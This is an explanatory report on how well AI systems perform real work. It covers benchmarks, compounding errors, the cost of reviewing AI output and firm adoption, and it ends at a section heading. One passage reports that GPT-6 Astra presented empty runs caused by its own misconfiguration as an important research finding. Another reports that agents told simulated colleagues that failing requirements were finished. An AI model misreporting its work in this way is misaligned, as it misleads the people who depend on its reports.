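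This seems to be because the hours a person needs reflect what is difficult for humans. A skilled musician can transcribe a piece of music quickly, but the models still can't do it. Some digital art and coding projects that take a person hours take a model minutes. APEX-Agents also fits this pattern. Its tasks take a person about two hours, less than a third as long as GDPval's, but the best model in February 2026 scored 30% on it.

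Visual output explains more of the gap between results on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index. Most GDPval tasks are research and writing, delivered as text or ordinary office files. The Remote Labor Index includes animations, floor plans, audio and 3D models, and AI systems have been weaker at this kind of work. In one project, a client wanted an engagement ring redesigned around a marquise-cut stone, which is a pointed oval. Fable 5's version was much better than those of earlier models, but the prongs holding the stone were rounded crudely enough for a jeweller to notice.

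An agent's results also depend on its tools. Brand and Burnham point out that the early tests ran on Linux, where professional programs such as Photoshop and Fusion 360 don't work, so agents had to use less capable substitutes. Agents in the first runs also had only one hour per project, for work that took freelancers 29 hours on average. The Center has since given agents up to 24 hours, a powerful graphics processor where needed, and more than 30 applications. It also added a second AI agent that criticises the work as a demanding client would, and the first agent then revises it.

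It is unclear how much of the rise to 15.8% comes from better models and how much from the better set-up. Claude Opus 4.5 already had a much longer time limit and more software but scored only about 4%, so those changes alone did not raise the score much. The critic came later, and the Center says it improves results but does not give a figure. The three models tested in July are easier to compare with one another because all of them had the new set-up, although Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project instead of the standard $50.

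Small changes to instructions can also improve results. In GDPval, over half of the PDFs that GPT-5 produced contained stray black squares. Patwardhan and colleagues gave it instructions that included converting its files into images and checking them before finishing. The squares disappeared, and the model's win rate rose by five percentage points. A competent employee would presumably have checked the file before sending it, but the squares weren't evidence that GPT-5 couldn't do the underlying analysis.

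Some of these weaknesses may be temporary. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and took roughly 40 minutes per task in simulations. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took roughly 75 minutes.

### Working out what the job is

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both give the AI everything it needs in one message with attached files. The AI then hands in a single result and can't ask questions or respond to feedback. This is fairly close to some freelance work but quite different from office work, where a large part of the job may be finding out what someone wants. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and found that models did worse when given less context.

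One test, APEX-Agents, adds irrelevant files to its tasks. A task about a data breach, for example, comes with files on an unrelated client and on privacy laws from outside the European Union, and the agent has to work out which files matter. Brand and Burnham think this probably makes the tasks more realistic, but they cannot say how closely the added clutter resembles the clutter in real work.

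In a test that used a real organisation, Epoch gave six models about the same context as a new employee, along with a workspace and a Google account (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The 11 tasks included designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model had one attempt at each task, with no human help. The models did better on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis than on work requiring broader judgement.

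*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an example of poor judgement by GPT-6 Astra. While running a small experiment on other AI models, it set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. A reader who saw only the finished report might well have believed this finding.

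Simulated workplaces also make the agent get information from colleagues. In *CoworkerBench* (2026), the agent takes over someone's position, along with their mailbox, files and message threads. The opening message gives the agent's position but not its tasks, which it has to find out from a handbook and the previous holder's records. ORGWorld simulates nine-hour workdays at a company with nine business systems, a handbook and 15 colleagues. The agent has routine duties and a larger project, parts of which only its colleagues can complete, and new events keep changing its priorities.

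Of the 18 models that Wong tested, 13 completed fewer than 20% of the workdays, but Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%. The best systems can therefore often complete a workday that involves colleagues and interruptions, at least when the colleagues are simulated and a program can check whether the work is done. Real colleagues may be less helpful, and a lot of office work has no result that a program could check.

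Agents struggled much more in SWE-CoWork, which spreads the requirements for a piece of software among 26 simulated colleagues and various records. Claude Opus 5.5 sent 93% of its first questions on a topic to the right colleague but obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. Agents often failed to follow up when a colleague put off answering. Of the requirements that agents told colleagues were finished, 31% failed their tests.

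### Partly right and finished

The leading models in SWE-CoWork passed about 63% of the tests for new behaviour in the software but completed fewer than 8% of the assignments. Epoch found a similar gap. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the criteria on average, but Hong and colleagues say that Epoch would have rejected or revised every result if an employee had submitted it.

Some of this is simple multiplication. Suppose an assignment has six requirements and an agent has a 63% chance of meeting each, independently of the others. Its chance of meeting all six is:

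0.63 × 0.63 × 0.63 × 0.63 × 0.63 × 0.63 ≈ 6%

If failures were independent, raising the chance of meeting each requirement to 79% would raise the chance of finishing the assignment to about 24%. A moderate improvement on each requirement would then make finishing the assignment much more likely.

Xuan's results suggest that they aren't. Giving agents all the requirements at the start raised the share of tests passed by about 16 percentage points for two models, GPT-6 Astra and Seed Evolving, but they completed no more assignments than before. This is probably because most assignments contain something the models still can't do, so doing better on the rest doesn't help. This is also a reason not to read Epoch's 65% as two thirds of the way to automation. Hong and colleagues warn that the models may be meeting the easier criteria, for instance by proposing promising research directions without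 turning them into workable experiments.

A pass mark can also make steady progress look sudden. The Center for AI Safety compared three recent models on the same floor plan, advertisement and ring. The better models drew more accurate plans, smoother animations and more detailed 3D objects, but none of Fable 5's three results would have been acceptable to a client, so the score for these projects stayed at zero. If the next model passes on many more projects, the automation rate will jump, even if quality improves no more than it did last time.

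AI ability could arrive in narrow jumps, with one kind of work after another suddenly becoming automatable, or it could rise across many kinds of work at once. The results on freelance projects look more like a broad rise, with a high standard for passing. Ability is also uneven across fields. When GDPx launched in November 2026, Opus 5.5 led in chip design, hardware design and quantitative trading, Gemini 4 Carbon led in biology and software engineering, and GPT-6 Astra led in AI research and materials science. Models from the same company sometimes had similar strengths, which suggests that part of the unevenness comes from how companies train them.

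### Tests that are hard on purpose

Test designers tend to choose difficult tasks because they can't tell good models apart if every model succeeds. Low scores are therefore a poor guide to how models would do on ordinary work. APEX-Agents used language models to help make its tasks harder, and it is unclear how far this took them from the usual work of bankers, consultants and lawyers.

Kan and colleagues say they chose 11 fields for GDPx where the most capable models earn a high return, because they expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from such fields. They left out government, real estate and insurance on this basis. They criticise GDPval and another broad test, Agents' Last Exam, for choosing fields by their share of GDP or by O*NET's categories, and they consider GDPval outdated because it predates the wide use of agents. Choosing fields by return is reasonable for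 comparing frontier models but bad for finding out how much ordinary knowledge work AI can do. GDPval's approach is better for that purpose, however old its tasks are.

The best model scored 12% on GDPx at launch. Nearly every model scored zero in finance and law, where a task counts only if the whole answer is right. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that by late November GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 19.3% and Fable 5.2 16.4%. Some failures in these scores have nothing to do with ability, because safety filters sometimes block tasks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment (making AI systems behave as intended). The paper gives results with and without these fields. The lower scores, which include them, are a defensible measure of usefulness, because a customer gets nothing from a blocked task.

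Epoch's choice of tasks also affected its result, though less obviously. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates this step in its daily work. Leaving out such tasks keeps the test informative, but it is also part of the reason that none of the remaining 11 tasks was fully automated. AI could do at least one routine task that Epoch tried, but none of the harder ones to the standard of an employee. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two models and four others on Epoch's tasks, and no model met the standard.

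Other quirks push scores up. About 5% of GDPval's public tasks assume a date that has since passed, such as a request to analyse the energy market for the first half of 2025. A model with web access can now look up what happened, which the professional who wrote the reference answer could not do.

### AI graders

Expert grading is slow and expensive, so some benchmarks have tried AI graders. How well this works depends on the type of output. APEX-Agents uses an AI grader to check answers against a list of facts, and about 90% of the answers are text. Brand and Burnham find this reasonable. GDPval's experimental AI grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time, close to the 71% rate at which experts agreed with one another.

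On the Remote Labor Index, AI grading failed badly. The Center for AI Safety built a grader that opened both pieces of work and judged whether a client would accept the AI's. The Center adjusted it until it matched human evaluators on four earlier models, which had passed on 3.3% of projects, and then applied it to two newer ones:

| Model | Human evaluators | AI grader |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
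| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The grader was two to three times too generous, although it ranked the models in nearly the right order. One of GPT-5.5's projects shows how this can happen. The brief asked for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture from an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture should have been based on was misshapen and had no surface textures. To notice this, a grader has to open the 3D file in the right program and look around, and operating such programs is one of the things current AI does worst. This kind of grading error could become more common as models get better at producing work that looks finished.

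Human grading has its own problems. Mazeika and colleagues report that their evaluators agreed with one another more than 94% of the time, but only 2.5% of projects passed. Two evaluators who each passed 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time, because both would fail nearly everything. The agreement figure therefore gives little reassurance about the few projects close to the pass mark, which matter most. The written justification that evaluators must give for each decision is probably a better safeguard.

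### What a high score implies

The 74% score on GDPval is good evidence that, given a clear request and the right files, AI can often produce a document that an expert likes at least as much as a professional's. It does not mean that AI can do 74% of the work in those 44 occupations, because the test leaves out meetings, unclear instructions and everything that happens before someone writes the request. Likewise, a score of 15.8% on the Remote Labor Index does not mean that AI can do 15.8% of remote work.

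Brand and Burnham expect that AI with near-perfect scores on GDPval, APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index would change how people in these professions work without replacing them. Workers would spend less time carrying out tasks and more time planning, delegating and checking, as many programmers already do. This seems right for those three tests, but it is less convincing for tests like ORGWorld, where the agent has to discover and organise the work itself. A perfect score there would be much stronger evidence that AI could fill a whole position, although it would still come from a simulation.

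Low scores on the Remote Labor Index can also understate how useful AI is. The index doesn't count work that is somewhat worse than an experienced professional's, though an employer may be happy with it at a tenth of the price. Nor does it count the hour that a draft may save its user even if no client would accept it.

None of these scores measures whether using AI saves money. Mazeika and colleagues measure this with "autoflation", the percentage by which the total cost of all the projects falls if each one goes to the cheapest worker, human or AI, that can complete it. Suppose two projects cost $200 each from a freelancer, and an AI system attempts both for $50 each and succeeds at one. Autoflation counts $50 for the success and $200 for the other project, so the total falls from $400 to $250, a saving of 37.5%. But a buyer who didn't know in advance which attempt would fail would pay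 for both attempts and then hire the freelancer for the failed project. That comes to $300, a saving of 25% before counting the time spent checking the results.

If the success rate is low, failed attempts can cost more than the successes save. If Fable 5 had used its full $150 on each of the 240 projects, its 38 acceptable results would have cost about $950 each, compared with an average freelance price of $633. The actual cost was lower because many attempts stayed under the limit. Each acceptable result would cost far less at GDPval's success rates, so a buyer needs to know how often AI succeeds at the kind of work they want done, and whether they can tell when it has failed.

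## Why automating tasks does not automate the job

An AI system that does most of a job's tasks well may still be unable to do the job, because the tasks depend on one another. An error in an early task can ruin the later ones, and someone has to check the work. The effect on workers is hard to predict, because the tasks they keep can become more or less valuable.

### Errors over many steps

Suppose a piece of work takes ten steps, each step succeeds 95% of the time, and a single error spoils the result. If errors are independent, the chance that all ten steps succeed is:

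0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%

At 99% per step the chance is about 90%, so four extra points per step cut the failure rate from 40% to 10%.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same arithmetic to ask how long a task can get before the success rate falls to some level *s*. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, the answer is:

number of steps = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

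If steps succeed or fail independently, a task with a 50% chance of success can have about 14 steps when each step succeeds 95% of the time, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. Going from 99% to 99.9% would barely show up in a test of single steps, but it makes tasks ten times as long feasible.

This arithmetic assumes that nobody corrects errors. If an agent or a colleague fixes four out of five errors before they do damage, a step that succeeded 95% of the time in effect succeeds 99% of the time, and the ten-step task succeeds 90% of the time. Automatic tests reveal many programming errors immediately, whereas a flawed legal argument may go unnoticed until the other side reads it. Agents are still poor at correcting themselves. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of 2,518 runs in which agents seldom noticed their mistakes and often could not recover after the first one.

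The arithmetic also assumes that errors are independent. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tests this by giving agents the same pieces of a software workflow separately and as a chain. GPT-5.5 completed 94.9% of the separate pieces, which predicts a 35% success rate for a chain of 20. The actual rate was 72.7%. Part of the gap probably comes from grading, since the chain test checks only the final result and the earlier results it depends on. The other likely reason is that failures cluster, meaning that a model that can handle the start of a workflow can usually handle the rest.

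Errors can also cause more errors, which makes long tasks harder than the arithmetic predicts. Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running total, gave them all the numbers and instructions they needed, and planted wrong totals in the record of earlier turns. The more errors the record contained, the more new ones the models made. Models that reason before answering did not have this problem, and GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps in one turn. But adding numbers is a simple, well-defined task. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), which covers longer decision-making tasks, accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 44% in the last. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that one mid-sized model, Qwen3 30B, completed 22% of long tasks, compared with the 33% predicted from its results on short ones.

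Averages make it hard to tell whether the risk of failure changes as a task goes on. Toby Ord proposed in 2025 that an agent faces a constant risk for each minute a person would need to do the task, then abandoned the idea in 2026 because the risk seemed to decline. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out that a mixture of tasks can produce the same decline. If half of all tasks carry a 20% risk per step and half carry 1%, most runs on the riskier tasks fail early. The average risk among the remaining runs then falls, even though the risk per step within each task stays the same.

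Multiplying success rates is therefore only a rough guide. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, concludes that runs tend to either go well or fail seriously, and that researchers can't yet reliably predict what makes a run fail. So an employer needs someone to check every run, even if most are fine.

### Jobs as O-rings

Economists were multiplying success rates long before language models. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, named a model of production after the seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. A product requires *n* tasks, and *q* is the share of the product's maximum value that survives a worker's performance of one task. Leaving out capital and the scale of the firm, output is proportional to:

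*q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ

A *q* of 0.95 could mean that a worker has a 5% chance of making the product worthless, or that the worker always reduces its value by 5%. Hiring more people does not compensate for low quality. For example, two mediocre chefs cannot replace a good one.

In this model, good work on one task makes good work on the others more valuable. Raising the last worker's *q* from 0.90 to 0.95 adds 3% of the product's maximum value if the other tasks preserve 60% of that value, and 4.5% if they preserve 90%.

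*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies the model to a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks. When a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend longer on the rest and do them better. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism.

Alex Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, works through the mathematics for the case where quality is proportional to time. Imagine an analyst who spends two hours on each of four tasks, and set the quality of each at 1, so that output is also 1. If AI takes over one task at the same quality, the analyst has two hours and 40 minutes for each of the other three, and their quality rises to 1.33:

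1 × 1.33 × 1.33 × 1.33 ≈ 2.37

Output more than doubles. It would still rise if AI did its task less well than the analyst, as long as the quality was above about 42% of the analyst's.

These gains are unrealistically large for most jobs, because spending a third more time on a task rarely makes the result a third better. If quality rose with the square root of time instead, output would increase by 54%. Extra attention may barely improve a task such as entering invoices. The focus mechanism is more plausible for a difficult negotiation or diagnosis, where an employer would gladly pay for better work.

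Gans and Goldfarb conclude that pay can rise when AI automates part of a job, and that exposure indices overstate displacement when tasks depend on one another. This seems right about the individual worker's productivity, but the employer may still need fewer workers. In *The Last Ten Per Cent* (2026), Gans discusses a remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone does the remaining 10%. If that last tenth takes as long per case as before, one person can handle as many cases as ten people did. Employment will then fall unless customers buy ten times as much or the remaining work expands. Gans accepts that it might fall, and that lawyers in this position could have less work and fewer colleagues.

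Imas also argues that jobs with few tasks are at greater risk. If a firm buys a $10 million system that automates one of a worker's 20 tasks, it still needs the worker for the other 19. If the system automates the worker's only remaining task, the firm saves the whole salary. By this reasoning, long-haul truck drivers are at greater risk than management consultants, even though the drivers are less exposed to language models.

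### Checking and redoing AI's work

A worker who delegates a task to AI still has to review the result and fix the failures. Suppose a task takes an accountant 60 minutes, reviewing an AI draft takes 15, and the accountant has to redo 35% of drafts from scratch. The expected time is:

15 + 0.35 × 60 = 36 minutes

The AI succeeds in 65% of attempts but saves only 40% of the time the accountant spends on these tasks. If the tasks fill 16 hours of a 40-hour week, the accountant saves 6.4 hours, which is useful but not nearly enough to replace the accountant.

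Delegation saves time when review takes less than the success rate multiplied by the time the task takes by hand, which here is 0.65 × 60 = 39 minutes. With the same review time and failure rate, delegating a task that takes 20 minutes by hand would take 22 minutes.

Patwardhan and colleagues made the same calculation for GDPval's office tasks. Professionals needed an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 to review an AI's attempt. The table shows how many times faster the work gets under three assumptions. The win rate leaves out ties.

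| Model | Win rate | No review or redoing | One AI attempt, then redo failures | Repeated AI attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× |

GPT-5 produced its work 90 times as fast as a professional, but with the time for reviewing and redoing that work included, the whole process took about 360 minutes, compared with 404 for a professional working alone. Professionals would have been better off without GPT-4o.

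These models are now old. If review still took 109 minutes, GPT-5.2 Pro's win rate of 60% would give a speed-up of about 1.5 under the same formula, or 1.9 if ties count as successes. In the second case, review would take half of the remaining time. Even a model that never failed would give a speed-up of only 3.7 if a professional still had to spend 109 minutes checking its work. Further large savings therefore depend on faster checking, or on trusting AI enough to check less.

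The formula understates the benefit of using the model in some ways. It assumes that a professional redoes any draft that loses the comparison, although experts most often rated GPT-5's losing work as acceptable but subpar. Reviewers would probably also get faster with practice. But the formula also overstates the benefit, because it assumes that reviewers notice every failure and leaves out the harm from catastrophic mistakes. Experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing results as catastrophic, meaning that using them would be harmful or dangerously wrong. The figures for repeated attempts also treat each attempt as independent, but a model that lacks a necessary skill will probably fail again.

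### Giving AI several steps at once

Reviewing AI's work takes less time if one check covers several steps. Demirer and colleagues model this as an "AI chain", a run of consecutive steps that AI completes without handing work back to a person, who checks only the final output. For instance, a data scientist could ask AI to find data, analyse it and draft a report, and then read only the report. Adding a step to the chain requires no extra checking but makes the whole attempt more likely to fail. The worker tries again after each failure, so the expected time is the time for one check divided by the chance that every step succeeds.

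Their main example has three steps, with times in arbitrary units:

| Step | Time by hand | Time to prompt and check one AI attempt | AI success rate | Cheapest way to do the step alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 95% | By hand: 25 |
| 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | By hand: 6 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 90% | With AI: 4.4 |

Done separately, the steps take 35.4 units of a worker's time. As a chain, they take:

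4 / (0.95 × 0.30 × 0.90) ≈ 15.6

The firm gives step 2 to AI even though AI is bad at it. If a person did that step, the chain would break, and someone would have to do or check the expensive first step separately.

The saving depends heavily on how easily a worker can check the final output. The AI completes the chain only about once in four attempts, and the example assumes that a worker can recognise each failure in four units of time. Someone reading a report may not notice that the AI fetched the wrong data at the start. If a reliable check took ten units because the worker had to trace the earlier steps, the chain would take 39 units and the firm would do better to handle the steps separately. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that checking could take longer for longer chains, but leave this out to keep the model simple.

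The order of steps matters too. In another example, a job has two steps that suit AI fairly well and two that don't. If they alternate, AI isn't worth using and the job takes 28 units. If the two suitable steps are next to each other, one check can cover both, and the total falls to about 24. An exposure index would give both versions the same score.

To test the model, Demirer and colleagues combined O\*NET's tasks with records of how people use Claude. O\*NET does not list tasks in the order people do them, so a language model sequenced them. Tasks done with AI came in runs averaging 1.45 tasks, longer than in any typical random reshuffling. A task was about 11 percentage points more likely to be done with AI for each adjacent task that was also done with AI, or four to six points after controlling for the kind of occupation or task. With these controls, AI use two tasks away made no clear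 difference.

The evidence that scattered tasks hold back AI use is weaker. A 2025 draft, *The Economic Impacts of Generative AI on the Structure of Work*, reported substantially lower AI use in occupations where the suitable tasks were more scattered. The October 2026 version no longer detects this effect in the O\*NET data, but does find it in a separate catalogue of 525 groups of business activities, such as procurement, for which practitioners had recorded the order of the activities. Demirer and colleagues suggest that the effect appears where the order is measured well. This is plausible, but the catalogue covers a narrower range of work, and its AI labels come from matching each activity to the most similar O\*NET task.

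These results are all correlations, and neighbouring tasks may resemble each other in ways the controls miss. The average run was 1.45 tasks, so most runs were a single task. However, the usage records date from 2025, and today's agents can handle much longer sequences.

### Expert and inexpert tasks

Automation also changes who is qualified to do the remaining work. Autor and Thompson (2025) argue in *Expertise* that its effect on an occupation depends on whether it removes the tasks that require the most expertise or the least. If software takes over the simple tasks, the rest of the job is harder on average and fewer people can do it, so pay rises and employment falls. If software takes over the difficult tasks, more people qualify, so employment rises and pay falls.

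Computers greatly changed the work of accounting clerks and inventory clerks. Accounting clerks lost basic bookkeeping but kept problem-solving tasks that require training. Inventory clerks lost tasks such as computing prices and kept counting, stocking and weighing.

| Occupation | Jobs, 1980 | Jobs, 2018 | Hourly pay, 1980 | Hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
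| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

After adjusting for inflation, accounting clerks' pay rose 39% while their numbers fell by almost a third. Inventory clerks' numbers nearly tripled and their pay fell 13%. An index based only on the number of routine tasks in each occupation would not have shown this difference.

Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 American occupations. They compared task descriptions from 1977 and 2018 to see which tasks had disappeared and which were new. They measured expertise by the words in each description, treating uncommon words specific to a field, such as engineering or plumbing, as a sign of more expertise. Occupations whose remaining tasks came to require more expertise tended to gain in pay and lose employment relative to other occupations. The number of tasks had a separate effect. Occupations that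 gained tasks also tended to gain jobs.

Other changes also affected these occupations over the four decades. Growing demand for warehouse work could explain the increase in inventory clerks, but on its own it would tend to raise their pay, not lower it. The evidence on accounting clerks is more ambiguous. Autor and Thompson concede that the number of these clerks may have fallen because each could do more work and demand for bookkeeping did not grow enough to keep up, rather than because too few people were qualified.

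The theory does not predict what AI will do to a given occupation. If AI handles a lawyer's routine document review and leaves the strategy, the job requires more expertise. If it supplies the legal analysis and leaves someone to collect documents and reassure the client, the job requires less expertise, and the lawyer may face competition from people without a law degree. Both could happen in the same profession as AI improves.

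### When an agent takes over the whole job

These arguments mostly assume that people keep some part of the job. In Autor and Thompson's model, for example, workers in the occupation must do whatever tasks remain. A capable enough agent could leave them none, because it would also work out what needs doing, coordinate with colleagues, and find and correct its own errors. The Argument's *AI can do work. Can it do a job?* similarly argues that AI capable of displacing many workers would have to pursue goals as well as act independently.

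The O-ring model gives firms a reason to want such an agent. If machines do nine of ten tasks almost perfectly, errors in the tenth become more costly, and the firm will pay more to have it done well. Automation therefore raises the value of a person who does the tenth task, but only until a machine does it better, when the firm has the same reason to choose the machine. A reader of Imas's essay commented that workers in such jobs could become steadily more valuable until AI suddenly replaces them. Rising pay in an exposed occupation is therefore weak evidence that the occupation is safe. Autor and Thompson take this possibility seriously, and their later essay *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026) considers scenarios that include human labour becoming completely obsolete.

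Many jobs could also disappear before AI can do everything. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) describes an arrangement in which AI does most of a job's tasks while people handle exceptions and check results. Imagine that ten people process insurance claims, and AI takes over 90% of the claims without review. If the remaining claims take three times as long as the average claim used to, they amount to 30% of the old workload. Three people can do that work, so seven positions disappear.

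The clearest evidence of whole-job automation would be a fall to nearly zero in the human time spent on each finished piece of work, without more errors reaching customers. That time should include writing instructions, checking results, handling exceptions and repairing mistakes. A drop in staff numbers is weaker evidence, because demand may have fallen or colleagues may have absorbed the remaining tasks. The fall in human time would also have to last, since firms sometimes bring people back when quality drops.

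Tests can give earlier signs that an agent is ready to take over a position. It should complete the same assignment reliably across repeated runs, including runs where something goes wrong early. The simulated workdays that Claude Fable 5.2 completed about 70% of the time are a step toward this kind of test. A stronger test would give an agent a real position for several months, with real colleagues and no one quietly fixing its work.

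## What AI is used for at work and why firms adopt it unevenly

Usage records show that people apply AI to far fewer tasks than it could speed up. Most firms have also changed less than their employees' use of chatbots might suggest, partly because a firm has to give AI the right information, decide who is responsible for its mistakes and reorganise work around it.

### Turning conversations into an exposure measure

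Since 2025, Anthropic's Economic Index reports have tracked how people use Claude. A language model matches each conversation in a sample to the O*NET task it most resembles and labels how the person worked with Claude. In the June 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) counts a conversation as automated if the user hands over a task, such as "translate this document", with little further input, or only asks for changes to the result. In the remaining conversations, Claude helps the user learn something or work through a task, or gives feedback the user asked for.

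How much people delegate depends heavily on the product. In 2025, about half of chat use was automated, compared with 77% of business use through Anthropic's API, which lets a firm's own software send work to Claude (Anthropic, 2025). The June 2026 edition found that a typical chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while a typical session in Claude Code, an agent built mainly for programming, took one prompt.

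Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in *Labor market impacts of AI*, used these records to build a measure called observed exposure. A task counts as covered if the 2023 halving test rated it as feasible for a language model and the records contain enough work-related use of Claude for it. Automated use then gets full weight and assistance gets half weight. The score for an occupation is:

observed exposure = sum over covered tasks of (share of working time × weight)

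Take an invented office clerk with four tasks:

| Task | Share of time | Feasible for AI? | Use in the records | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enter data from forms | 30% | Yes | Automated | 30% × 1 = 30% |
| Draft letters | 20% | Yes | Assistance | 20% × 0.5 = 10% |
| Book travel | 20% | Yes | Too little to count | 0% |
| Receive visitors | 30% | No | None | 0% |

AI could speed up tasks that fill 70% of the clerk's time, but observed exposure is 40%. That doesn't mean AI has taken over 40% of clerks' work, because a task with enough use to pass the threshold counts for the whole occupation, even if most clerks still do it by hand. The half weight, by contrast, lowers observed exposure. If every clerk used AI for every task, but only as an assistant, the figure would be no higher than 50%.

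Massenkoff and McCrory acknowledge these weights and thresholds are judgement calls. They tried many alternatives and found the ranking of occupations hardly changed. As with the older exposure scores, the ranking is more trustworthy than the percentages.

### The gap between possible and actual use

AI could theoretically cover 94% of tasks in computer and mathematical occupations, but observed exposure is 33%. In office and administrative work, it could theoretically cover 90%. Fortune (2026) notes that AI could also cover most tasks in management, law, and business and finance, but that actual use in most sectors is a fraction of what is theoretically possible.

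Some occupations score much higher than their groups. The Decoder lists computer programmers at 74.5%, customer service representatives at 70.1% and data entry workers at 67.1%. But 30% of workers are in occupations with no measured exposure, including cooks, bartenders and motorcycle mechanics. The usage data behind these scores come from August and November 2025, so current use is probably higher.

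The 2023 index rated authorising drug refills for pharmacies as fully exposed, and Massenkoff and McCrory agree that a language model could speed up the task, but they never saw anyone use Claude for it. They suggest general reasons for such gaps between exposure and use, including model limitations, legal restrictions, and the need for particular software and for a person to check the result.

Use is also becoming less concentrated. The January 2026 edition of Anthropic's Economic Index found more than 3,000 work tasks in the company's chat records, but the ten most common made up 24% of conversations. By February the top ten made up 19%, according to *Anthropic Economic Index report*. This was partly because programming was moving from chat to the API and people were asking more everyday questions, so the fall is only weak evidence that AI is spreading to new kinds of work.

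### Data from one company's users

Claude's users are not typical workers. Anthropic surveyed a sample of them in 2026 and linked about 9,700 responses to usage data. Around 30% of respondents worked in computer and mathematical occupations, which employ 4% of American workers. Only 12% were women, and they tended to delegate less than men in similar occupations.

Matching conversations to tasks also doesn't show who is using the AI. Managers made up 23% of the respondents, but management tasks accounted for only 4% of sessions. Managers were probably using Claude for other work, such as writing code or marketing copy, which the index counts as programmers' and marketers' work. Some of programmers' high exposure may therefore come from people in other jobs who have started to write software.

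*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's study of its own users, found that programming accounted for only about 4% of messages from consumers, and that writing was the most common use at work. Microsoft researchers built a similar score for occupations from conversations with the company's Copilot assistant. *Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026) reports that this score is high for writing, editing, programming, sales and customer service. In all three companies' records, people use AI mostly for office work and communication, but an index based on ChatGPT alone would probably show a smaller lead for programmers.

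The records also leave out work that people do with other companies' models. This may be one reason Claude users' estimates of how much of their work AI could do were consistently higher than the observed exposure of their occupations. But the gap could also arise because users were asked what AI could do, not what they used it for, and because the people surveyed use AI more than most.

### Surveys of firms and workers

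Estimates of how many firms use AI vary widely. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that 88% of surveyed organisations used AI in 2025, and 70% used generative AI in at least one part of the business. The US Census Bureau's regular survey of businesses found that 3.7% used AI in autumn 2023 and 9.7% in August 2025. About a quarter of firms in the information sector used AI by then, roughly ten times the rate in hotels and restaurants.

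Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, found that AI use among firms with at least ten employees rose from 13.5% in 2024 to 20% in 2025. In 2024, 41% of firms with 250 or more employees used AI, compared with 11% of those with fewer than 50. These official figures are at least a year old, and adoption has almost certainly risen since.

Much of the disagreement comes from what the surveys count. Most firms are tiny. Fast Company Middle East cites federal data showing that about 88% of small businesses in the US have fewer than 20 employees. Suppose an economy has 88 firms with ten workers each and 12 firms with 200 each, and that AI use is 10% among the small firms and 50% among the large ones:

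share of firms using AI = (88 × 10% + 12 × 50%) / 100 ≈ 15%

share of workers in firms using AI = (880 × 10% + 2,400 × 50%) / 3,280 ≈ 39%

Both figures are for the same economy. A survey that mostly reaches large companies will get a result closer to the second, which probably partly explains the 88%.

The wording of the survey question also affects the estimates. For most of this period, the Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI to produce goods or services in the previous two weeks. An owner might reasonably say no even if half the staff use a chatbot to write emails, and might not know that they do. Surveys of workers pick up this unofficial use. Bick, Blandin and Deming's *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* found that 23% of employed Americans had used generative AI for work in the previous week in late 2024, when only around 6% of firms reported using AI. Worker surveys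 are better for measuring how many people have tried AI at work, and firm surveys for measuring how many businesses have made it part of how they operate.

Surveys about agents have similar problems. Stanford HAI reports that agent use was in single digits in nearly every business function in 2025, while Anthropic's *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report* found that 57% of organisations used agents for multi-stage work. A company that uses agents only for programming would count towards the 57% but not towards the figures for marketing, finance or any other function. Anthropic also sells agents, and the firms it surveyed were unusually advanced, with more than nine in ten using AI to help with coding. Even among them, only 16% used agents for work that spanned several functions.

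### Whether remote work helps firms adopt AI

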